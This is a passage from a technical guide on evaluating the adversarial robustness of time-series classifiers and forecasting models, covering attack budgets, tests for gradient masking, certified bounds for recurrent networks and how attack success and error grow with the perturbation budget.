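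Suppose an evaluator has 200 validation sequences, 1,000 test sequences and five values of ε, and can afford 10,000 gradient evaluations per sequence. In AttackBench's units, that is about 20,000 queries. The evaluator could use them on each validation sequence as follows:

| Purpose | Runs | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two losses, two optimisers and five step sizes at the middle ε | 20 runs of 100 iterations | 2,000 |
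| Extend the best three settings to find where success levels off | 3 runs of 1,000 iterations | 3,000 |
| Retune the step size at the smallest and largest ε | 10 runs of 200 iterations | 2,000 |
| Measure how much restarts add | 15 runs of 200 iterations | 3,000 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that success levels off by 200 iterations. Three settings go on to the longer runs because attacks with small steps can start slowly and later overtake those with larger steps.

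On the test set, the evaluator doesn't need to attack every sequence at all five budgets, because an adversarial example at one ε is also valid at every larger ε. The evaluator can start with the middle budget, then move to a smaller one after a success or a larger one after a failure, which takes at most three budgets per sequence. Each budget can have 15 runs of 200 iterations, perhaps ten with the best setting and five with the best setting for the other loss. Three budgets then use up to 9,000 evaluations per sequence, and the remaining 1,000 can go to one long run at the largest ε at which the attack failed. If these long runs succeed on more than a few sequences, 200 iterations were not enough.

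The full procedure takes at most 12 million gradient evaluations, including two million for tuning. Attacking the test set will usually take fewer than the remaining 10 million, because each attack can stop at its first success. A minimum-norm attack could instead use the 10,000 evaluations for ten runs of 1,000 iterations each and estimate the results for every ε at once.

A recurrent network processes a sequence of 630 readings one at a time, so 9,000 forward passes take 5.67 million sequential updates. Running all 15 starts in parallel would cut this to 378,000.

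## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

When an attack fails on a recording, either no change within the budget alters the label, or the attack missed one that does. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, retested several published defences against adversarial attacks. One image classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 95 percent in its original test to 1 percent after they repaired the attack.

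Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, so that attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, found no single procedure that deals with masking in every setting, so evaluators rely on several separate tests.

### Warning signs and how to test them

FGSM's altered recording lies within the budget that PGD searches, so a well-run PGD attack should do at least as much damage. If FGSM succeeds more often, PGD's steps may be too short, too few or too long, as in the ablation on network traffic, or the software may discard successes from earlier iterations. The evaluator can rerun PGD on the recordings where only FGSM succeeded, using a larger K and several step sizes, and check the label after every iteration. PGD is guaranteed to do no worse than FGSM if one run starts from the FGSM result and any success is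 kept.

Success should also never fall as ε grows. If it does, the attack at the larger budget has missed changes that it found at the smaller one. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, counts a change found at one budget as found at every larger one. This improves the estimate, but the resulting curve can't fall, so it can't show when the attack has missed something. The study nevertheless lists a steadily rising curve among its four tests for masking. The separate PGD runs are more informative, and their loss rose steadily with the budget in 35 of 40 cases.

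With an unlimited budget, an attack can turn any recording into one that the model assigns to another class, so it should always succeed unless the model gives every input the same label. If it fails, the search may have encountered zero gradients or become stuck in a flat region. Pintor's group runs this test on ten inputs and treats even one failure as a warning. If the attack can normally change only some time steps or channels, the evaluator should lift that restriction for the test, because the unchanged readings may be enough to determine the label.

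If an attack fails with an unlimited budget, its result at a small ε may still be right, because an attack can get stuck far from the original recording and still work well close to it. Pintor and colleagues ran this unlimited-budget test on six image models with published robustness results, and the attack failed on between two and ten of the ten inputs for every model. They call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because they didn't go on to find attacks that lowered those models' accuracy.

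Comparing PGD with random noise takes little computation. Noise normally does far less damage than an attack of the same amplitude, so if it fools the model where PGD fails, the gradient is probably misleading. A gradient-free attack is a stricter test. SPSA, for example, estimates the slope of the loss from its values at two points on opposite sides of the current input, so a fault in backpropagation doesn't affect it. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* accepts a PGD result only if the loss SPSA reaches is no more than one millionth higher. If the gradient-free attack does worse than PGD, that is only weak evidence that the PGD result is reliable, because gradient-free attacks usually need far more computation to succeed.

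If the loss is still rising at the last iteration, the attack stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues flag a run when the last ten iterations' share of the total improvement in the best loss reaches 1 percent. For example, if the best loss rises from 0.2 to 2.0 over 100 iterations and is 1.9 after 90, the last ten contribute 0.1 of the 1.8 improvement, or 5.6 percent. That run needs more iterations or larger steps.

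The most direct test is to measure the gradient. Pintor and colleagues flag an attack if the software can't compute the gradient or if its norm is zero. In a recurrent network, a normal overall norm can hide the fading described earlier, so the evaluator still needs the plot of gradient size at each time step. Preprocessing can also cause zero gradients. For example, rounding readings to a sensor's resolution has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat its derivative as 1 in the backward pass.

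Noisy gradients need a different test because their size may look normal. Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within a distance of 0.001 of the input and flag a problem if the loss changes by 10 percent or more on average. Averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input often gives the attack a usable direction.

### What the repairs changed

Pintor and colleagues check for zero and noisy gradients before the attack, for discarded successes and unfinished runs after it, and run the unlimited-budget test if the attack still fails without explanation. Five of their seven retested image defences show how much the repairs can matter:

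| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Original robust accuracy | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, which makes the model very confident | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 1% |
| Activations that keep only the largest values | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble of varied models | Only ten iterations | 48% | 0% |
| Detector that rejects suspicious inputs | Very small gradients without rescaling, too few iterations | 77% | 1% |
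| JPEG compression of the input | Attack computed on a model without the compression | 74% | 1% |

These checks were still needed with Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy loss, it left the distilled model at 99 percent accuracy, higher than in the original test. It did break the ensemble, where the only problem with the original test was that the attack had not finished.

Pintor and colleagues applied the method to a model that recognises spoken keywords as well as to image models. They warn that a stronger attack may still succeed even when the method raises no alarm. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many evaluations use mismatched models, unverified attack code or unequal amounts of computation. Checking one attack's loss curve won't reveal all of these problems.

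### An iterative attack that failed on one LSTM

The August 2026 GENADA study contains a clear case of a weak attack on a sequence classifier. Baronov and colleagues compared FGSM and a ten-step iterative FGSM with attacks from a learned generator, a neural network that reads a recording and outputs a perturbation. They trained the generator with the classifier's gradients, but it doesn't need them to attack a new recording. The iterative version of the generator attack applies the generator several times, with a smaller change each time.

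They attacked an LSTM, a transformer called PatchTST and a convolutional network on three two-class datasets. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of all test recordings whose predicted label changed:

| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Generator | Iterative generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
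| PowerCons | Convolutional | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | Convolutional | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | Convolutional | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

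On PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, iterative FGSM has a fooling rate of only 11.3 percent against the LSTM, compared with 88.7 percent against the convolutional network. With the iterative generator, the rates are much closer, at 67.4 percent for the LSTM and 74.4 percent for the convolutional network. The LSTM therefore looked more robust mostly because the gradient attack failed against it.

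The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Baronov and colleagues used perturbation budgets (ε) from 0.3 to 0.4 and don't state which value goes with which result. If iterative FGSM was run at 0.3 and the iterative generator at 0.4, the larger budget could explain part of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if at least 56 percent of the recordings became vulnerable only as ε rose from 0.3 to 0.4, which is unlikely.

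The fooling rate is another possible source of error because it also counts changes from a wrong label to the correct one. A large FGSM step can overshoot and accidentally correct a mistake. Such corrections could explain FGSM's lead over iterative FGSM only if the LSTM mislabeled at least a quarter of the clean recordings, and the iterative generator's lead only if the LSTM mislabeled more than half.

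The attack on the PowerCons LSTM more likely failed because of that particular trained model, or how the attack's settings suited it, than because of vanishing gradients. Iterative FGSM fooled the LSTMs on GunPoint and Strawberry more than 80 percent of the time, even though those recordings are longer, at 150 and 235 readings compared with 144 for PowerCons.

Zero gradients at the clean recording can't explain why FGSM did better, either. Both attacks start there and compute the same first gradient, so a zero would stop both. Several other explanations remain open:

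- The step size may have been too small. Baronov and colleagues allow α to be anywhere from ε/10 to ε and don't give the value for this test.
- Small steps may have climbed to a nearby peak in the loss without changing the label, while FGSM's single large step passed over it.
- The attack may have changed the label partway through and then lost the success by returning its final point.

A run of 100 iterations with α = ε/4, a margin loss and a label check at every iteration would test all three. Starting a second run from the iterative generator's output would show whether the gradient attack fails everywhere or only when it starts at the clean recording.

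The generator's figures are the best from several generator architectures, whereas the figures for iterative FGSM were not selected this way. The table therefore doesn't show that learned attacks are generally better, and iterative FGSM had the highest fooling rate in six of the nine cases. But every label that a generator changes within the budget is a real failure of the classifier, however many generators the researchers tried.

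FGSM beat its iterative version only on the PowerCons LSTM. It fooled the GunPoint convolutional network on 6.4 percent of recordings, while the iterative attack fooled it on 98.9 percent, so an evaluator who used only FGSM would have wrongly concluded that this network was robust.

### A comparison in which FGSM came out ahead

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack*, compared FGSM, BIM and PGD on seven models. The classification task was to tell from brain-wave recordings whether a person's eyes were open. Accuracy fell as follows:

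| Model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82% | 59% | 72% | 62% |
| Stacked LSTM | 82% | 62% | 74% | 67% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 81% | 59% | 74% | 61% |
| Simple recurrent network | 75% | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| Convolutional network | 77% | 66% | 74% | 65% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 76% | 54% | 69% | 59% |
| Convolutional LSTM | 79% | 61% | 75% | 56% |

FGSM was the strongest attack on five of the seven models, and BIM was the weakest on all seven. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM does little damage because it starts at the original input, but FGSM also starts there. They also attacked forecasting models on five datasets. On three of these, PGD did no more damage than BIM on any model, even though PGD uses a random start.

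Steps too small or too few to reach the edge of the budget are an unlikely cause. Galib and Bashyal used ε between 0.1 and 0.3 and α between 0.1 and 0.2, so three steps in a constant direction are enough to reach it. They don't give the number of iterations for the attacks, but they used five when they trained models on adversarial examples. If α was at least as large as ε, BIM's first step, after clipping, was identical to FGSM's. BIM could then do worse than FGSM only if a later iteration undid a success from the first step.

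The comparison may not have used equal budgets, because Galib and Bashyal tuned ε and α separately for each attack and model. Unequal budgets could explain the results on one of the forecasting datasets, power consumption, where prediction error under FGSM was 2.4 to 3.1 times the error under BIM. A nearly linear model would show roughly that ratio if FGSM had ε = 0.3 and BIM had ε = 0.1. On the temperature data, the two attacks produced the same error to two decimal places. Without the ε and α used for each attack and model, we can't conclude from these results that FGSM is the stronger attack.

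### Failure at the full pixel range

*Busting the Paper Ballot*, the 2025 study of voting systems, covers images, but it includes an unusually clear unlimited-budget test. The researchers trained models to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot, then ran Auto-PGD on 1,000 correctly classified images with budgets from 4/255 to 255/255 of the pixel range. At 255/255, the attack can replace a blank bubble with any image, including a marked one, so robust accuracy should be zero.

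With cross-entropy, it was well above zero for five of the six convolutional models. Some models had seen only clear marks in training, and others had also seen borderline ones:

| Model and training marks | Cross-entropy, ε = 64/255 | Cross-entropy, ε = 255/255 | Margin loss, ε = 64/255 | Margin loss, ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline | 64.5% | 64.4% | 0% | 0% |
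| Small network, clear | 100% | 50% | 58.4% | 0% |
| Small network, borderline | 49.8% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, borderline | 0% | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the loss solved the problem in every case. The accuracy of the transformers and the linear models fell to zero with either loss, so only the convolutional networks had the problem.

Attack success also fell as the budget grew. The ResNet-20 trained on borderline marks had 16.8 percent robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 but 64.7 percent at 16/255. With the margin loss, its robust accuracy was zero at 4/255. None of these models had a defence against attacks, and the masking came from the rounding error in cross-entropy described earlier. The gradient was exactly zero for an image whose two class scores differed by about 98, but not for a similar image where they differed by about 37. A sequence classifier trained on easily separated classes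 could have the same problem.

On the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, PGD, Auto-PGD and a momentum attack left accuracy at 100 percent at every budget, while FGSM reduced it to 50 percent at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. The researchers list all four attacks as using cross-entropy, but they also found zero gradients at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images they tested on this model, which should have stopped FGSM too. The FGSM code may have computed its gradient differently, since its results almost match those of Auto-PGD with the margin loss.

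### Certified bounds for recurrent networks

A verifier tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label. The largest budget for which it succeeds on a recording is the certified radius. The smallest label-changing perturbation must then lie between two measured values:

certified radius ≤ smallest label-changing perturbation ≤ smallest successful attack

Suppose a verifier proves that a recording is safe up to ε = 0.03, and the best attack first succeeds at ε = 0.15. The true limit could be anywhere between these values. At ε = 0.1, the attack fails and the verifier can't certify the recording, so we don't know whether the model is robust on it.

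A verifier replaces each reading with a range, such as the original value plus or minus ε, and calculates the range of values each part of the network can take. It certifies the recording if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The ranges are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose one hidden unit equals x + 1, another equals x, and the score is the first minus the second, so it is always 1. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a simple method calculates ranges of 0.9 to 1.1 for the first unit and −0.1 to 0.1 for the second, and therefore 0.8 to 1.2 for the score. This range is too wide because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

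Better verifiers track such links but must still replace each curved activation function with straight lines above and below it. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, explain that in a recurrent network, the error from this approximation passes into later time steps and can accumulate. The verifier may then fail to certify recordings that are in fact robust.

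Lin and Hong reduce the approximation error by splitting a hidden unit's input range at zero. The ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is a straight line on each half and the approximation at that unit becomes exact. In their illustrative example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its rival at most 0.21, so the verifier can't certify the input. After one split, these bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one half and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct class scores higher in both halves, which proves that the input is safe. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting many units quickly requires too much computation, and they split only the units that seem to matter most.

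The choice of verifier can change the certified share dramatically. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, compared three verifiers on LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits as short sequences of frames. DeepPrism is their own. At ε = 0.012, the verifiers certified these shares:

| Frames per image | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
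|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 7 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

All three verifiers analysed the same network in each row, so RNN-Guard's certified share for the four-frame network was at least 43 percentage points below the true robust share. More computation also helps. On a two-layer network at ε = 0.020, Lin and colleagues raised DeepPrism's certified share from 7 to 64 percent by dividing the ranges more finely, which took a little over twice as long.

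All three verifiers certified fewer inputs with seven frames than with four. The two rows use different networks, so part of the drop may be a real loss of robustness, but accumulated error probably contributes. CERN's windows have up to 630 time steps, far more than either.

Published results for recurrent networks usually give the share certified at one ε, not a radius for each input. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RNN-Guard, report certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD for film-review classifiers. The attack could change the embedding of every word by up to 0.03 in each coordinate:

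| Model | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 0.4% | 44.7% | 44.3 |
| LSTM | On PGD examples | 0.7% | 62.1% | 61.5 |
| LSTM | For certification | 65.3% | 67.6% | 2.3 |
| Simple recurrent network | On PGD examples | 49.8% | 67.0% | 17.2 |
| Simple recurrent network | For certification | 65.3% | 65.7% | 0.4 |

For the ordinary LSTM, 44 percent of reviews are neither proved safe nor shown to be vulnerable. That share falls almost to zero when training directly rewards bounds that the verifier can prove. However, this training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 75.2 to 73.9 percent for the LSTM and from 75.0 to 67.6 percent for the simple recurrent network.

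Verification is newer for state-space models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that used such range calculations to train or verify selective state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. It also describes another 2026 method whose robustness bounds contain terms that grow linearly with sequence length.

Certificates can also be used to check the evaluation. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a valid adversarial example within a certified radius contradicts the guarantee. Accuracy under attack therefore cannot be lower than certified accuracy on the same inputs and budget.

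Zhang and colleagues report accuracies under attack that are lower than the certified accuracies, which should be impossible when both tests use the same inputs and budget. They also ran a stronger attack that searches automatically for good settings, and they present its results as further support for their method. At the same stated ε of 0.03, this attack reduced the simple recurrent network trained on PGD examples to 29.5 percent accuracy, although the verifier had certified 49.8 percent. The network trained for certification fell to 61.4 percent, below its certified 65.3 percent. Either the two tests used different inputs or budgets, or there is an error in the attack or the verifier. An evaluator who finds such a conflict can take one certified input that the attack supposedly broke, measure the size of the perturbation, and run the altered input through the original model.

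## How success and induced error grow with the budget

Two models can have the same robust accuracy at one perturbation budget ε and very different robust accuracy at twice that budget. Evaluators therefore plot a success curve, which shows the attack success rate or robust accuracy at each ε.

### Building and reading the curve

Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 test sequences correctly before an attack. With ε = 0.1, the attack flips the labels of 60 of those 180. The attack success rate is 60/180, or 33 percent. Robust accuracy is 120/200, or 60 percent. The two figures don't add up to 100 percent because the 20 sequences that the model mislabeled from the start count only toward robust accuracy. They are related by

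robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

which here is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60. The evaluator repeats the attack at other budgets:

| ε | Labels flipped, out of 180 | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 11% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 130 | 72% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 170 | 94% | 5% |

The counts are cumulative, so a sequence that flips at one budget also counts at every larger one.

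The slope of the curve shows how quickly sequences fail as the budget grows. Here it is steepest between 0.05 and 0.1, where 40 labels flip. Another 70 flip between 0.1 and 0.2, but that range is twice as wide. By the first-order estimate, each label flips when ε is roughly the margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. If that ratio were the same for every sequence, accuracy would drop from 90 percent to zero at a single ε. The more the ratio varies, the more gradually accuracy falls. The curve can be summarized by the budget at which half the initially correct labels have flipped, which is about 0.14 here if the curve is straight between the measured points.

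With 200 test sequences, a robust accuracy of 60 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Small differences between two models' curves may therefore be due to chance, although testing both models on the same sequences makes the comparison more precise.

### Several percentages from one experiment

The fooling rate also counts changes to predictions that were already wrong. Suppose the attack at ε = 0.1 also changes the predictions for eight of the 20 misclassified sequences, and five of the eight become correct. The fooling rate is 68/200, or 34 percent. Accuracy after the attack is 125/200, or 62.5 percent, so the accuracy drop is 27.5 percentage points, or 31 percent of the original accuracy. A paper could therefore report the result of this experiment as 33 percent, 34 percent, 27.5 percentage points or 31 percent.

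The accuracy drop also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, attacked models for 54 datasets from the UCR archive. BIM reduced accuracy from 83.1 to 0.5 percent on Adiac and from 37.8 to 1.6 percent on InlineSkate. The drop was 82.6 points on Adiac and only 36.2 on InlineSkate, mainly because the InlineSkate model was less accurate before the attack. The attack success rates were similar, at about 99 percent on Adiac and 96 percent on InlineSkate.

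Papers can define a metric differently even when they use the same name. Fink and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs whose prediction the attack fails to change, whether or not that prediction was correct. Taken literally, this is 100 percent minus the fooling rate, so the curve would start at 100 percent instead of at their classifier's clean accuracy of 93.9 percent.

### Average accuracy over a range of budgets

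To compare curves with a single number, an evaluator can calculate average accuracy over a range of ε. The trapezoid rule treats the curve as straight between measured points. For each interval, it multiplies the width by the average of the accuracies at the two ends:

| Interval | Width | Average accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.0425 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0350 |
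| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.0425 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0150 |

The areas add up to 0.135. Dividing by the full width of 0.3 gives an average accuracy of 45 percent. The plain average of the five accuracies is 52 percent, which is too high because three of the five budgets are in the first third of the range.

The same model averages 77.5 percent over budgets from 0 to 0.1, so averages are comparable only over the same range. The choice of range can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with accuracies of 70, 68, 64, 48 and 30 percent at the same five budgets would average 67.5 percent up to 0.1, ten points below the first model, but 54 percent up to 0.3, nine points above it.

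Rajhans and Khawarey call this average the Robustness Index and warn against comparing indices with different maximum budgets. The index depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness. Under FGSM, their phishing classifier had a lower index than their traffic classifier (0.610 versus 0.692), but a higher clean accuracy (0.857 versus 0.774). On average, the phishing classifier lost 29 percent of its clean accuracy and the traffic classifier lost 11 percent.

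### The 2019 study of 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran an early large study of attacks on time-series classifiers, covering all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. On each dataset they trained a ResNet with nine convolutional layers, which averages its filter outputs over time before classifying. They attacked the test recordings with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1, a value they chose by rule of thumb from work on images, and left BIM's other settings at the software's defaults.

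FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2 percent on average and BIM by 56.89 percent. These figures appear to be percentage points. On Beef, a dataset of meat spectra, the reported reductions are 56.7 and 66.7 percent. Rathore and colleagues, who used the same group's trained models, list a clean accuracy of 76.7 percent for Beef. Subtracting the reductions leaves 20 and 10 percent, or 6 and 3 of the 30 test recordings. If the reductions were relative, the larger one would not leave a whole number of recordings.

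The averages may slightly understate the damage, because Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' attacks targeted the predicted labels instead of the true test labels. If the classifier has already misclassified a recording, an attack that changes the prediction may make it correct. Rathore and colleagues used the true labels, and their BIM reduced accuracy on Beef to 0 percent. Differences in BIM's settings could also explain part of the gap between the two studies' results.

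The FordA dataset contains recordings of engine noise, each with 500 readings, and the task is to detect a fault. At a budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy by 57.9 percent and BIM by 70.2 percent. As ε increased, BIM drove accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM became less effective. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that FGSM moves every reading by the full ε whether or not that helps, while BIM can adjust in small steps. FGSM's decline is a failure of the attack, since a larger budget still allows the smaller changes that succeeded.

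ItalyPowerDemand was much harder to attack, and both attacks needed an ε of about 0.3. Each recording has only 24 readings of electricity demand, and the model classifies it as winter or summer. Length is probably not the only factor, since three of the six datasets hardest to attack contain simulated data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that the classes in these datasets are easy to tell apart by design, so small changes may not be enough to make the model confuse them.

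BIM had a smaller advantage over FGSM when the altered recordings were tested on a second convolutional network that hadn't been attacked directly. That network's accuracy fell by 38.2 percent with FGSM and 42.8 percent with BIM, a gap of less than 5 points, compared with nearly 14 on the first network. Extra iterations therefore helped mostly against the network that supplied the gradients.

In Rathore and colleagues' tests at ε = 0.1, BIM reduced accuracy from 93.3 percent to zero on Car but only from 100 to 96.7 percent on Two_Patterns. At this budget, accuracy on Car can fall no further, while accuracy on Two_Patterns has barely begun to fall. An average over many datasets at one ε combines such cases, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change at a slightly different budget.

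They also plotted full curves of accuracy against ε for the Car dataset. Accuracy fell as ε increased, then levelled off or rose slightly. They think it stopped falling because very large changes distort the recording so much that the model predicts a random class. Their BIM also took ten steps of size ε/2, so the steps got larger as the budget grew.

### Curves for recent classifiers

Fink and colleagues (2026) tested CERN's convolutional classifier against PGD at three budgets, scaling each channel's budget to the standard deviation of its readings in the window. Robust accuracy was 87.2 percent when PGD could change each reading by up to 0.06 standard deviations, 79.4 percent at 0.12, and 39.2 percent at 0.24. The middle budget is their conservative upper estimate of plausible sensor fluctuations. Testing only that budget would not show that doubling it cuts accuracy in half.

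The accuracy measured at each budget also depends on the attack software and on whether the altered inputs are valid. At the middle budget, PGD with the same settings left 79.4 percent accuracy in the Foolbox library and 83.8 percent in the ART library. A naive Foolbox attack on the normalised readings appeared to reduce accuracy to 9.5 percent, but accuracy was 76.7 percent when Fink and colleagues checked the altered recordings against the real preprocessing and noise limits. Most of the apparent successes were inputs that the deployed system would never receive or would still classify correctly.

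For recurrent, transformer and state-space classifiers, the recent results described in earlier sections mostly cover a single budget. Baronov and colleagues compared three architectures, but not over a range of budgets. They mentioned S4, a state-space model, as a strong method for long sequences but didn't attack it. Qi and colleagues attacked state-space models, but on images and with one budget for each dataset. A fair comparison of the four families would need the same signals, the same range of ε and an attack tuned separately for each model. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from these studies whether one family's accuracy falls faster than another's as ε grows.

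### Error before and after the label flips

Attack success is a yes-or-no result for each sequence, but the model's scores change throughout the attack. In the earlier example with 100 readings, a margin of 1 and a gradient of 0.05 per reading, the margin falls by 5ε. With two classes, this gives:

| ε | Margin | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
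| 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | Correct |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | Correct |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | Tied |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 | Wrong |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | Wrong |

As the budget grows, the induced error (how far the attack moves the model's output) rises steadily, while the success rate for this sequence jumps from 0 to 100 percent just above ε = 0.2. The induced error at ε = 0.1 may still matter if someone uses the probabilities. CERN's operators look for the crystal's alignment in a curve of class probabilities over time, and Fink and colleagues found that their attack on overlapping windows roughly scaled those curves. An attack that lowers the curve's peak without changing any label could make the alignment harder to see.

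Average loss is a poor substitute for success rate because a few very wrong predictions can dominate the average. Suppose one attack flips 10 of 100 labels, with a loss of 6 on each of those sequences and 0.01 on each of the other 90. A second attack flips 60 labels, with a loss of 0.8 on each of those sequences and 0.3 on each of the other 40. The average loss is about 0.6 in both cases, but the success rates are 10 and 60 percent.

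If the evaluator wants only the success rate, each run can stop when the label first changes. In the table's example, PGD with α = 0.05 reaches a tie after four steps and flips the label on the fifth, with the correct class still at 44 percent. This success is narrow, and rounding the altered readings to the sensor's resolution might undo it. Running the attack for three more steps, to ε = 0.4, lowers the correct class to 27 percent.

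Measuring the worst loss or margin within the budget therefore requires running the attack for all K iterations and keeping the most damaging point it visits. Stopping early would underestimate the induced error, especially for fragile sequences, whose labels flip after a few steps. One run can give both results if it records the first success and then continues. An evaluator who wants successes that can survive small disturbances can require, for instance, a margin below −1, which raises this sequence's threshold from 0.2 to 0.4.

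### Models with numerical outputs

A forecasting model has no label to flip, so the evaluator plots prediction error against ε. Let e be the size of the original error and G the L1 norm of the forecast's gradient. If the model is close to linear and the attack pushes the forecast further from the truth, then

absolute error ≈ e + εG, squared error ≈ (e + εG)²

With an original error of e = 0.1 and G = 2, the absolute error is 0.3 at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = 0.2, or three and five times the original. The squared error is 9 and 25 times its original value, so its curve bends upward even if the model is equally sensitive at every budget.

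Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, measured such a curve for an LSTM that predicts a household's electricity use. The data ran from 0 to 1, and the root-mean-square error on unaltered data was 0.076:

| ε | Error under FGSM | Error under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.287 |
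| 0.20 | 0.304 | 0.378 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.458 |

Both curves are nearly straight, as the linear estimate predicts. BIM used a step size of 0.01 and ran more iterations at larger budgets, so it could always use the full budget. The LSTM predicted each day from the previous day alone, so the test doesn't show how error grows when a recurrent network reads a long sequence.

Their second LSTM predicts how many days a hard disk has left before it fails. They call it inherently robust to small budgets because an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 raised its error by less than 5 percent. However, the disk data ran from 0 to 255, so even 0.2 was less than 0.1 percent of the range. At ε = 11, or 4.3 percent of the range, FGSM raised the error by 317 percent. The electricity model was less sensitive relative to the range of its data, since FGSM at 5 percent of the range raised its error by only 54 percent.

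*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* tested another recurrent model, SegRNN, with budgets from 5 to 20 percent of each reading. Its error rose with the budget under every attack, and the differences between attacks widened. The paper also compares four architectures at a budget of 10 percent. Under its strongest attack that changes each reading consistently across windows, mean squared error rose by these amounts:

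| Data | FreTS (feed-forward) | SegRNN (recurrent) | TimesNet (convolutional) | iTransformer (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.5% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Electricity use | 15.5% | 14.8% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Road traffic | 8.5% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 11.4% |

The transformer model was the least affected on the first dataset and by far the most affected on the second, so one dataset isn't enough to rank the architectures.

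PGD with a random start and α = ε/K loses about a quarter of its effect when the gradient's signs never change, as these experiments also illustrate. On the traffic data, BIM and FGSM gave identical results for all four models, which suggests that the signs were constant. On three of those models, PGD raised error by 3.6, 2.8 and 3.1 percent, compared with 4.8, 3.8 and 4.1 percent for FGSM, so the ratios are all close to 0.75. Plotting PGD's error at the stated ε would therefore place those points too far to the right.

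### Foundation models for time series

A time-series foundation model learns from many kinds of data and can forecast a new series without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready*. The budget limited the share of time steps the attack could change and how much it could change each one. When the attack could change only some steps, it changed the most recent ones, because the gradients were largest near the start of the forecast.

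The largest allowed change is ε times the variance of the input series. Variance is in squared units, so ε is hard to compare across datasets unless the series have the same scale. With ε = 0.25, a series with a standard deviation of 10 could change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, but one with a standard deviation of 0.1 could change by only 0.025 standard deviations.

PGD ran for 300 iterations with a step size of 0.05. The untargeted version pushed the forecast away from the model's original forecast, because an attacker wouldn't know the future values. The two forecasts are identical at the start, so the gradient of the squared distance between them is zero, and such an attack has to begin from a slightly altered input.

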